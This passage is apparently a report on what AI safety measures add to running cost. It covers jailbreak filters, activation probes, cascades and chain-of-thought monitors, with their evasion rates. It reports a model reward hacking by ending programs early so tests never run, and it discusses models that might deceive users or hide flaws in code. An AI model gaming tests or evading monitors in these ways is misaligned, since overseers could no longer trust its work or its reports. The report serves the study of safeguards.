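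None of this tested safety measures, but it bears on some of them. If developers keep dangerous material out of the training data and lose some harmless facts with it, best-of-n won't recover those facts, however large n is. Leike counts the restrictions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a performance tax because they blocked some legitimate requests, and having the system try four times doesn't help a user whose request is blocked. In both cases there is a performance tax, but no value of *T* measures it.

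Extra samples can even make the result worse. Best-of-n uses a scoring model to pick the best answer, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the scorer's mistakes matter more as *n* grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the scorer rates highly. The paper proposes a more cautious selection method that is less prone to this problem. With the ordinary method, performance may peak and then fall as a developer adds samples, without ever reaching *Z*.

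Vivek Hebbar, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, sorts people's expectations by the size of the overhead. In one group, a safe and broadly superhuman AI either can't be built with any realistic amount of computing or needs between 2 and 25 orders of magnitude more computing than an unsafe one. In another, the safe version needs between 1 percent and a hundred times more, and several rivals are still competing. Christiano's figure suits the second group. In the first, an overhead of 25 orders of magnitude effectively means that the problem is unsolved, and Christiano advised against measuring this kind of jump directly.

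### Waiting that money does not remove

Christiano's scheme also has trouble with time. A company can buy faster answers by splitting a model across more chips, since each chip then has fewer parameters to fetch. But the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer of the model, and those messages take longer as the group grows. Erdil adds the two effects together:

time per token = 2*k*(√*G* − 1) + *pN* / (*GM*)

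*G* is the number of chips, *k* is the time for one round of messages through all the layers, and *pN* / *M* is the time a single chip would need to fetch all the parameters. As *G* grows, the first term rises and the second falls, so even a buyer who does not care about cost has a best number of chips, beyond which adding more makes the answer slower.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, a single H100 chip would need about 42 milliseconds per token. Under Erdil's assumptions about messages between chips, the fastest group has about 26 chips and takes about 4 milliseconds per token, or roughly 240 tokens a second. This group uses up to three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest arrangement. Erdil's formula is a simplification, and other kinds of chip have other limits, but they also have a maximum speed.

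At that speed, the 1,024 hidden reasoning tokens in OpenAI's example still take more than 4 seconds. The second assistant has to finish its 500-token draft and the checker then has to write its 100-token verdict, so the user sees nothing for at least 2.5 seconds. Only a different design, such as a checker that reads the draft as the model writes it, could shorten that wait.

Two designs with the same overhead can keep users waiting for different lengths of time. Suppose one writes four answers at once and keeps the best, while another writes an answer and then revises it three times. Each writes 2,000 tokens where an ordinary assistant writes 500, an overhead of 300 percent. At 50 tokens a second per answer, the parallel drafts are ready after 10 seconds and the last revision after 40. Leike's time-to-deployment tax does not include this difference because it counts only the months before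 release.

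## The view that running cost needs its own criterion

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts provides a basis for a third view, although he did not propose a separate test for running cost. He had searched the Alignment Forum for the word "competitive" and found that writers usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both. He defined a cost-competitive system as one that costs less than its competitors to "build and/or operate".

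Because of the "and/or", the definition does not settle which of two systems is more cost-competitive when one costs less to build but more to operate. Kokotajlo rates amplification as weaker on cost than some other approaches, without separating the cost of building from the cost of operating. As Hubinger describes amplification, nearly all the expense is in training, and the finished model answers on its own. The assistant with the checker costs the same to build as its rival but 57 percent more per answer. Both designs would rate poorly on cost, but amplification needs cheaper training and the assistant needs a cheaper check.

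Separating building from operating produces a third test. Hubinger's question about training already covers building. The question about operating is whether a provider could run the safe system for everyone who wants it, at the speed they expect, without spending much more on each answer than a rival does. This wording is an inference from Kokotajlo's definition. The third test deserves a place beside the other two only if the cost of operating behaves differently from the cost of building.

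### A cost that grows with use

Hubinger's training question concerns an expense that a developer can budget for before release. Running cost depends on what happens afterwards. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that trains one language model and sells its output by the token:

training cost = 6*ND* / *E*

running cost = 2*NS* / *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *S* the number of tokens the company sells, and *E* the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. The company fixes *D* before release, but *S* rises as long as people use the model. Quality depends on *N* and *D*, and affects profit through the price customers will pay. Hao and Merrill's model has separate terms for training cost, running cost and quality, although they were studying profits, not safety.

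The two costs are equal when *S* is three times *D*. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that point after selling 45 trillion, which takes 300 days at 1,500 tokens per answer and a hundred million answers a day. It would probably get there sooner, because chips run further below their peak speed when a model writes answers than when it trains. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed while a model learns from text, and 5 to 20 percent during reinforcement learning, in which the model mostly writes answers and learns from the scores.

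Use can also grow without new users. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, describes a job in which about 950 copies of Anthropic's model Claude searched biological data for 21 hours and consumed 210 million tokens. If a check had added 57 percent to the cost of each call, the job would have cost about as much as 330 million tokens without the check.

Over a few months, however, a company's bill may hardly change with use. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare it to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. When the number of chips is fixed, a safeguard leaves less capacity for customers. Chips that could produce 100 million unchecked answers a day could produce only about 64 million with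 the check. To serve the rest, a company has to find more chips quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Running cost therefore grows with use, but in the short run it may take the form of customers turned away or a few very expensive months.

### Why delay belongs with running cost

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts lists speed under performance, along with the quality of a system's thinking and the ability of many systems to work together. His definition of cost does not mention delay. Putting delay under running cost departs from that scheme, and the reason for doing so comes from how companies serve models.

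Erdil's formulas and Patil's measurements show that the same settings determine how long a user waits and how much an answer costs. If waiting counted as performance and money as cost, a provider could shift a checker's burden from one category to the other by changing how many requests share a chip, without improving the checker.

Another month of training delays the release by a month, but if the model stays the same size, each answer takes as long to produce as before.

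### Who pays for each answer

The company that trains a model does not always pay to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, and Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks run one of them, Kimi K3, for their own customers. Moonshot paid for the training, but Fireworks decides whether to add a filter and pays for any filter it adds. Hubinger's question about a team's lead over its rivals concerns developers like Moonshot, while companies like Fireworks pay the running cost.

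Even when one company does both, its customers may pay for much of the computing. By Sacra's figures, usage-based sales brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21 percent. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. A safeguard that makes a model write more tokens would raise those customers' bills unless Anthropic cut its prices.

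Hao and Merrill also model how a seller would divide the running cost with its buyers. They assume a company without competitors, whose sales fall in a straight line as its price rises. If *A* is the highest price anyone would pay and *c* is the running cost of each unit, the most profitable price is (*A* + *c*) / 2, so buyers bear half of any increase in running cost. Training cost is missing from this formula because the company has already spent that money, whatever price it charges.

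Suppose *A* is 10 cents an answer, and each answer costs the company 2.8 cents to produce without the check and 4.4 cents with it. The check raises the company's best price from 6.4 to 7.2 cents, so customers pay half of the extra 1.6 cents. The company sells 22 percent fewer answers and earns about 40 percent less from them. A safety measure that cost the same total in training would not change the price or the number of answers sold. If the company had competitors, prices would be closer to costs and customers would pay more than half of the extra cost.

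### A safeguard that a provider can switch off

A provider that removes a safety check from a running service starts saving money at once, whereas a developer cannot recover the money spent on safety training by undoing it. The provider therefore has a reason to reconsider the check whenever money or chips are short, even long after the system passed any test of competitiveness at its release.

This is an argument from incentives, and Anthropic's accounts show roughly how much money is involved. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, the company's compute costs rose 77 percent while its revenue rose 47 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Sacra puts spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at $9.9 billion. If safeguards had used a hypothetical 5 percent of this, switching them off would have freed about $495 million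 worth of capacity, and the company could have reduced its purchases of expensive short-term capacity by that amount.

Safety training is not permanent either. People have removed the refusals from open models, and developers decide how much to spend on safety for each new model. But a model without refusals costs about as much to run for the same answers, so nobody has a reason to remove them to save on computing. Run-time checks also benefit from being easy to change. When people find a new way to misuse a model, the provider can add or improve a filter the same day, without retraining the model.

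### Weighing the two costs

Let *t* be the training overhead of a safe design and *r* its running overhead, each as a fraction of what the ordinary version costs. Let *k* be the ordinary version's lifetime serving cost divided by its training cost. If training costs 1 unit, serving costs *k* units, and the safe design adds *t* to the first and *rk* to the second. So

total overhead = (*t* + *rk*) / (1 + *k*)

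The result is a weighted average, which lies between *t* and *r* and moves towards *r* as people use the model more. Suppose a design adds 2 percent to the cost of training and doubles the cost of every answer (*r* = 100 percent). A developer who spends three times as much on serving as on training has *k* = 3, and the total overhead is (0.02 + 3) / 4, or about 76 percent. For the same design, a developer who spends only a fifth as much on serving as on training has a total overhead of (0.02 + 0.2) / 1.2, or about 18 percent.

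The formula also gives the value of *k* above which a check costs more in total than extra training that makes the model equally safe. If the extra training adds 40 percent to the training cost and the check adds 20 percent to the cost of each answer, that value is 2.

The formula compares the two versions at the same number of answers. If the safe version's price drives customers away, it will produce fewer answers, and the developer's total running cost may hardly rise. A developer who measured the overhead from its own accounts could then conclude that the safety measure was cheap, when the total had stayed low because customers left.

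### What developers spend on serving

Developers do not publish *k*. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives neither the number of tokens its models processed nor the cost per token. The nearest substitute is a company's serving costs divided by its spending on computing for research and training in the same period. The last column gives the formula's result for the design with a 2 percent training overhead and a 100 percent running overhead.

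| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | *k* | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 0.05 | 7% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 0.27 | 23% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.45 | 32% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 0.57 | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 0.66 | 41% |

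The figures vary in quality. Epoch AI took those for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax from their stock-market listing documents. It took Anthropic's from press reports and calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". The 2024 figures for OpenAI also come from press reports, which Epoch AI collected. The 2025 figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which uses audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. These figures cover only what OpenAI paid Microsoft, and the accounts label the larger sum "research and development", which Zitron takes to mean mostly training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly, which would make *k* about 1 and the total overhead 51 percent.

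None of these values is near 3, but a single year's accounts probably understate *k* for a fast-growing company. The research spending is largely for models that customers will use later, while the serving costs are for models the company built earlier, when it was smaller. OpenAI's cost of revenue, mainly the cost of serving customers, was $7.5 billion in 2025. By Zitron's figures, that is 39 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year and 96 percent of what it spent the year before. Both research totals include more than computing.

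Anthropic's growth was even faster. Sacra puts its compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but does not separate research from serving. If only a quarter of that went to serving customers, the serving cost would still exceed all that Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025.

The value of *k* also depends on what counts as training. Much of the research total pays for experiments rather than the final run that produces the released model. Epoch AI reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing in 2024. If experiments took more than half of the $5.8 billion and serving took $1.8 billion, final runs took less than $1.1 billion, so serving cost at least 1.6 times as much. This helps reconcile the table with Erdil's statement that spending on inference has matched or passed the initial cost of training.

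A safeguard that doubled the cost of serving would have added $1.8 billion to OpenAI's costs in 2024. That is 31 percent of its whole computing bill, or more than 60 percent of what it spent on final training runs and serving. A company deciding whether it can afford the safeguard should use the first percentage, because it has to pay for experiments too. The second percentage is closer for a company that copies a published method and skips most of the experiments.

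### Whether performance already covers it

Someone who thinks two criteria are enough can accept all of this and still see no need for a third. If an assistant can fail Hubinger's performance criterion by costing too much or responding too slowly, the assessment already includes the checker's 1.6 cents and extra seconds, and a third criterion would count them twice.

Defining performance as only the quality of the work avoids the double counting. The objection also raises a harder question, which is whether this narrower definition is useful. Suppose two safe assistants each lose a tenth of their customers to a rival, one because it refuses too many harmless questions and the other because people must pay and wait for a check on its excellent answers. A broad test of performance gives both the same result, but they need different fixes. The first needs further training or a better objective,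 while the second needs a cheaper and faster checker, and more training of its main model would not help.

A broad reading also does not separate the model's cost from the circumstances of the company that runs it. Patil's measurements showed that a checker costs far more per token when few requests reach it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that took years to build and keeps Anthropic's costs down by assigning work to different kinds of chip at several cloud companies. The same safe model might therefore pass a broad test at Anthropic and fail it at a small company with few users. Designers who saw only the failure might abandon a sound design when they could have let a larger company run it.

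The two kinds of weakness can also have different results. A provider whose model is not good enough loses customers, but one whose safeguard is too expensive can keep them by removing the safeguard. The product would then score better on a broad test of performance because it had become less safe.

These replies do not show that a third criterion of equal rank is needed. Someone could keep Hubinger's two criteria, divide performance into ability, price and waiting time, and see just as clearly what needs fixing. But the replies do count against judging performance with a single verdict, and against leaving running costs out of an assessment, as Hubinger's paper mostly did.

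How often the extra question would change an assessment depends on both *k* and *r*, and *r* is much larger for a full debate than for a small filter. If *k* is 1 and the training overhead is 2 percent, a safeguard that adds 5 percent to the cost of each answer brings the total overhead to 3.5 percent, while one that doubles the cost of each answer brings it to 51 percent.

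## What filters and probes add to the cost

The best-documented case of a safety filter's cost is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their running overhead fell from about 24 percent to about 1 percent in a year. Anthropic has published costs, refusal rates and attack results for each version, which show where the savings came from and how far they might carry over to other models and dangers.

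### Anthropic's first filters

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material it was trained to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built two filters to catch them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. To train the filters, they wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate examples of each.

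The prototype used filters made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, and refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledged that the system might be too expensive and refuse too often to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then made new filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited them to chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the new filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the running cost and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

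The 23.7 percent is an estimate from price lists. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, so an average exchange cost 6.71 cents. One filter reads the input and writes a single token, and the other reads the answer and writes nothing. Together they read 19,930 tokens at Haiku's price of $0.80 per million, which comes to 1.59 cents, or 24 percent of 6.71. The estimate assumes the second filter reads each answer once, when it is complete, although in use it reads while the model writes.

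On the short question in the opening example, the two Haiku filters would have added about 11 percent to the cost of Sonnet's answer, compared with 57 percent for the checker. Sharma and colleagues also tried Sonnet itself as the filter, with instructions to reason in writing before each verdict. By the same arithmetic, that adds 100 percent.

The system refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built its successor at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the first system's overhead and refusal rate limited its viability for deployment.

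### Putting a cheaper check first

The first change made filtering more expensive. Separate filters for questions and answers can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single filter that reads both. Red-teamers, people whom Anthropic paid to attack the system, then found serious weaknesses about half as often. The new filter used a Haiku-sized model to read answers, where the old pair had used a smaller one, and it cost about 50 percent more than the old pair. That increase is relative to the cost of filtering, not the cost of the model. If the old pair added 23.7 percent to the cost of each answer, the single filter would have added about 36 percent.

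Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade. A cheap filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive filter, which makes the final decision. Since the cheap filter cannot refuse anything by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Its cost follows a formula that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had used the year before:

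cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs per exchange of the cheap and expensive filters, and *f* is the share of exchanges that the cheap filter passes on. In the 2026 cascade, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the expensive filter costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units. The cheap filter accounts for 77 percent of that, so making the expensive filter free would have saved less than a quarter of the total.

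The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single filter, but only part of that saving came from the two-stage design. Rebuilding the expensive filter from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and running it more efficiently cut the cost threefold without a cascade, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, so the published shares must be approximate.

Any further saving had to come mainly from the cheap filter. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which adds almost nothing to the cost and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. The formula then gives 0 + 0.055 units, about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction they report for the production system. Compared with the single filter, the cost fell about 40-fold.

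| System | Cost of filtering (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In its public summary, Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it describes as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The table shows a smaller improvement over Anthropic's later version of the old pair, which refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one does.

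The security results depend on few events. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and one in 198,000 against the final system. They counted a weakness as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the final system had been as weak as the old pair, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The savings do not seem to have reduced protection, but the evidence that protection improved is weaker.

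### Why a probe is nearly free

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A filter that is a separate model computes its own activations from the text, while a probe reuses the main model's. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks.

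Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

At about two operations per parameter, a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. The main model needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent to the main model's computation.

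A probe can detect most attacks even though it is a simple calculation. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 recorded attacks, and about 1.4 percent got through, nearly as few as got past a separate filter made from Haiku 4.5. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger it. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the filters did, which is one reason to have a second stage. The probe and the filter also tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stops more attacks than either does alone. In the production system, the probe's score still has 55 percent of the weight after an exchange reaches the expensive filter.

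Anthropic's 2025 test included a design between a probe and a full filter. Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the main model to recognise questions about biological weapons, and reused everything that the earlier layers had computed. This filter, which adds about one layer's worth of computing, did slightly better than a separate filter that costs about 25 percent as much as the main model. Because the real figures would reveal confidential details of the model, the costs of the cheap designs are only illustrative:

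| Filter in the 2025 test | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1% | Between separate filters that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate filter that costs 25% |
| Full-size model as a filter | 100% | Best |

Most of the 4.25 percent evidently comes from a question about harm that the developers add after the user's text, since a probe that needs the same question adds 3 percent to the running cost.

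The better detector is not always the better first stage of a cascade, because running it can leave less compute for the second stage. In the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second stage was the full-size model. If total overhead is capped at 5 percent, a cascade that starts with the retrained layer has 0.75 percent left for that model, enough to check one exchange in 133. A cascade that starts with the probe can check one in 20. The probe was the best first stage for overheads under 5 percent, and the retrained layer generally did better above that.

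The attackers in the 2025 data had targeted other filters on other Claude models, so the results may overstate how well the probe works. Red-teaming of the 2026 system partly addresses this concern, but only for a probe backed by a full filter.

Researchers working with open models have found similar savings. *When Do Model Internals Help?*, a 2026 comparison on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that probes detected harmful answers about as well as separate text-reading models at a much lower additional cost. On one model that had become less safe after harmless further training, a probe that blocked suspicious answers cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50 to 4 percent and slightly increased needless refusals. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes probes on the small helper networks that many services already run to speed up a model's writing by guessing its next tokens. In several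 languages, these probes matched or beat dedicated safety filters with 8 billion parameters.

### The same filter on a cheaper model

The two Haiku filters cost 1.59 cents per average exchange whichever model they guard. As a percentage, their cost depends on the price of that model. With the 2025 prices and the average exchange from Sharma and colleagues' sample, the overhead ranges from 5 to 285 percent:

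| Guarded model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of an average exchange | Overhead of the same two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 | 33.5 cents | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | 6.7 cents | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 / $4 | 1.8 cents | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 / $1.25 | 0.56 cents | 285% |

Models still differ in price. In late 2026, Anthropic's discounts for text a model has already read imply an input price of $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a quarter of the price for Claude Fable 5.2. A filter that adds 2 percent to Fable's cost would add about 8 percent to Sonnet's.

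Anthropic's figure of 1 percent should not be applied to every model, because the same system adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. The figure is for Opus 4.0, one of the most expensive models of 2025, while the production system that Anthropic tested guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 cost a fifth as much as Opus 4, so if computing costs follow prices, the same system would add about 5 percent to the cost of Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not explain how it reached 1 percent. A calculation from prices gives less than 0.2 percent for Opus, since the old pair adds 5 percent and the new system costs 3.5 percent as much as the old pair. Actual computing costs may differ less between models than prices do.

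The seller of a cheap model could use a smaller filter, but that weakens the protection. Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones were consistently harder to get past. A probe avoids part of this problem because it costs less to run on a smaller model. But it can only use what that model has computed, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that their retrained layer did so well in 2025 because it was on top of a very large model. A probe on a small model may therefore be cheap but work poorly.

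Cheap models may not need this protection. Anthropic developed the filters for models capable enough to give an amateur significant help in making such weapons, and most small models presumably fall well short of that. But smaller models become more capable every year, and if one reaches that level while its price stays low, the same filter will make up a much larger share of its cost.

### What Google and OpenAI report

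Google uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that having a comparably capable model monitor every conversation could double the cost of serving it. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that does the same job. They compared the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model that they instructed to act as a filter:

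| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

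Kramár and colleagues combine these errors into a single score, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack because real attacks are rare. By that score the probe (2.6 percent) comes close to Flash (2.0 percent), even though it misses twice as many of the disguised attacks. A cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to Flash, makes slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It makes the fewest errors when the probe sends 8 percent of prompts to Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking is less certain than the saving. If full monitoring would double the cost of serving, the cascade would add about 2 percent, similar to Anthropic's figure.

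Building a good probe can also be expensive. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful lines. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues found designs that learned from short prompts and worked on long ones, though these designs did no better on disguised attacks.

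OpenAI's figures are higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads the company's safety policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. The company can change the policy without retraining the model, which is useful when a new product creates unfamiliar risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing, an overhead of up to 19 percent on the computing used for everything else.

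OpenAI also puts small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner, for instance to pick out conversations about biology or self-harm. The 16 percent is a peak. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. OpenAI's filters also cover more subjects than Anthropic's and check images and video, so the difference between 19 percent and 1 percent reflects how much the filters check as well as how efficient the design is.

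### The added waiting time

A separate filter also takes time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives timings on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. Separate filters with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt. A probe took 26 milliseconds if it had to run the model just to get the activations, and about 4 if the model was already running to answer the user. In the opening example, where the first word appears after half a second, a 90-millisecond filter would lengthen that wait by 18 percent and a 4-millisecond probe by less than 1 percent.

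A filter on the user's input can add even less. It can run on other chips while the main model reads the same text, and because it is smaller, it can finish first. In a cascade, only the exchanges that reach the second stage have to wait, about one in eighteen in Anthropic's production system.

Checking the answer is harder because the user may have to wait for the whole draft, as in the opening example. Anthropic's filters avoid this by scoring the answer token by token and cutting it off when the score crosses a threshold. The user sees words immediately, but a harmful answer may reveal something before the filter stops it. Sharma and colleagues found that this had happened in 117 of the 10,000 answers to attacks they checked. OpenAI sometimes lets the answer through and runs Safety Reasoner afterwards, so that it can still intervene if the content is unsafe. This removes the delay but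 lets some users see unsafe content first.

### Dangers that are harder to screen for

All the low figures come from filters for a few kinds of misuse. Anthropic's cover weapons of mass destruction, and Google's cover cyberattacks and read only what the user writes. Filters that cover more subjects tend to refuse more. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method on a broader list of dangerous weapons knowledge, the filters refused about 1.74 percent of real traffic. For chemical weapons alone, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

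Accuracy may be more of an obstacle to breadth than computing cost. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small classifiers at once on a model's activations and lost only 2 to 3 percent of the serving speed. But classifiers of this kind were only about 80 percent accurate across 24 tasks. If the errors fall equally on harmful and harmless text, one such classifier would pass a fifth of harmless traffic to the second stage, nearly four times as much as Anthropic's probe does, and the cost of the cascade would rise in proportion. A thousand of them together would pass on nearly all traffic.

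Developers may also have to rebuild probes with each new version of a model, because a probe's weights fit one set of activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine changes to the model, such as further training or compression to make it cheaper to run.

Requests for help with weapons are rare and concern a few recognisable subjects, so a cheap check can dismiss about 95 percent of conversations. A model that subtly misled its own users could hide a flaw in a program or slant its advice in any conversation, on any subject. Developers can also generate thousands of examples of weapons requests to train a filter, but they usually have no reliable examples of their own model deceiving people. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes detected deceptive intent,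 which suggests that the cheap first stage might still work. They also cite *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which puts probes in front of more expensive monitors to pick out high-stakes conversations. A probe of that kind would not detect deception, but it could direct expensive checks to the conversations where deception would do the most damage.

The second stage would also need a stronger model. A small model can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, but finding a deliberate flaw in a long program may take a model about as capable as the one that wrote it. Overseers could also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which has its own costs. If checking an answer with a comparably capable model costs as much as producing it, then *c*<sub>2</sub> is 100 percent and the overhead is roughly *f*. The overhead would be about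 5.5 percent if a probe could pick out the right 5.5 percent of conversations, and close to 100 percent if no low-cost method could identify which conversations to check.

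## What longer reasoning, repeated checks and debate add to the cost

Anthropic's newest filters add little to running costs because a probe clears most conversations with very little computing. Some other safety measures need extra computing for every answer they protect, and this overhead can reach several hundred percent. A model may reason for longer, a second model may check its work in full, or two copies may debate before a judge.

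Longer reasoning could make a model safer in two ways, though the evidence for them differs. It gives overseers more text in which to spot misbehaviour, and it may help the model recognise an attack or a harmful request.

### Reasoning that an overseer can read

Part of the case for reading a model's reasoning comes from an OpenAI experiment. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a model that was learning to program by trial and reward. The model found ways to pass tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One common trick was to end the program early so that most of the tests never ran. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. It caught 95 percent of the cases of two common tricks when it saw the written reasoning as well as the actions, and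 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

A monitor mostly reads, which is cheaper than writing. OpenAI's sample answer has 1,186 output tokens, most of them reasoning. If the question has 1,000 tokens, the answer costs 5.5 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A monitor at the same price that reads the question and the full output, then writes a 100-token verdict, adds 2.1 cents, or 39 percent. If the monitor writes 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning before the verdict, it costs 6.1 cents, more than the answer.

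Monitors do improve when they reason for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that they improve faster with extra effort if they can see the model's reasoning than if they see only its actions and answers. The study's main subject is monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, including its misbehaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, which run in 24 test environments, and sorted them into three types:

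- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can measure some property of the result independently, for instance whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

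The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = (share of true cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that flags 90 percent of true cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Intervention tests need a correction, since some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate for true cases is adjusted for this.

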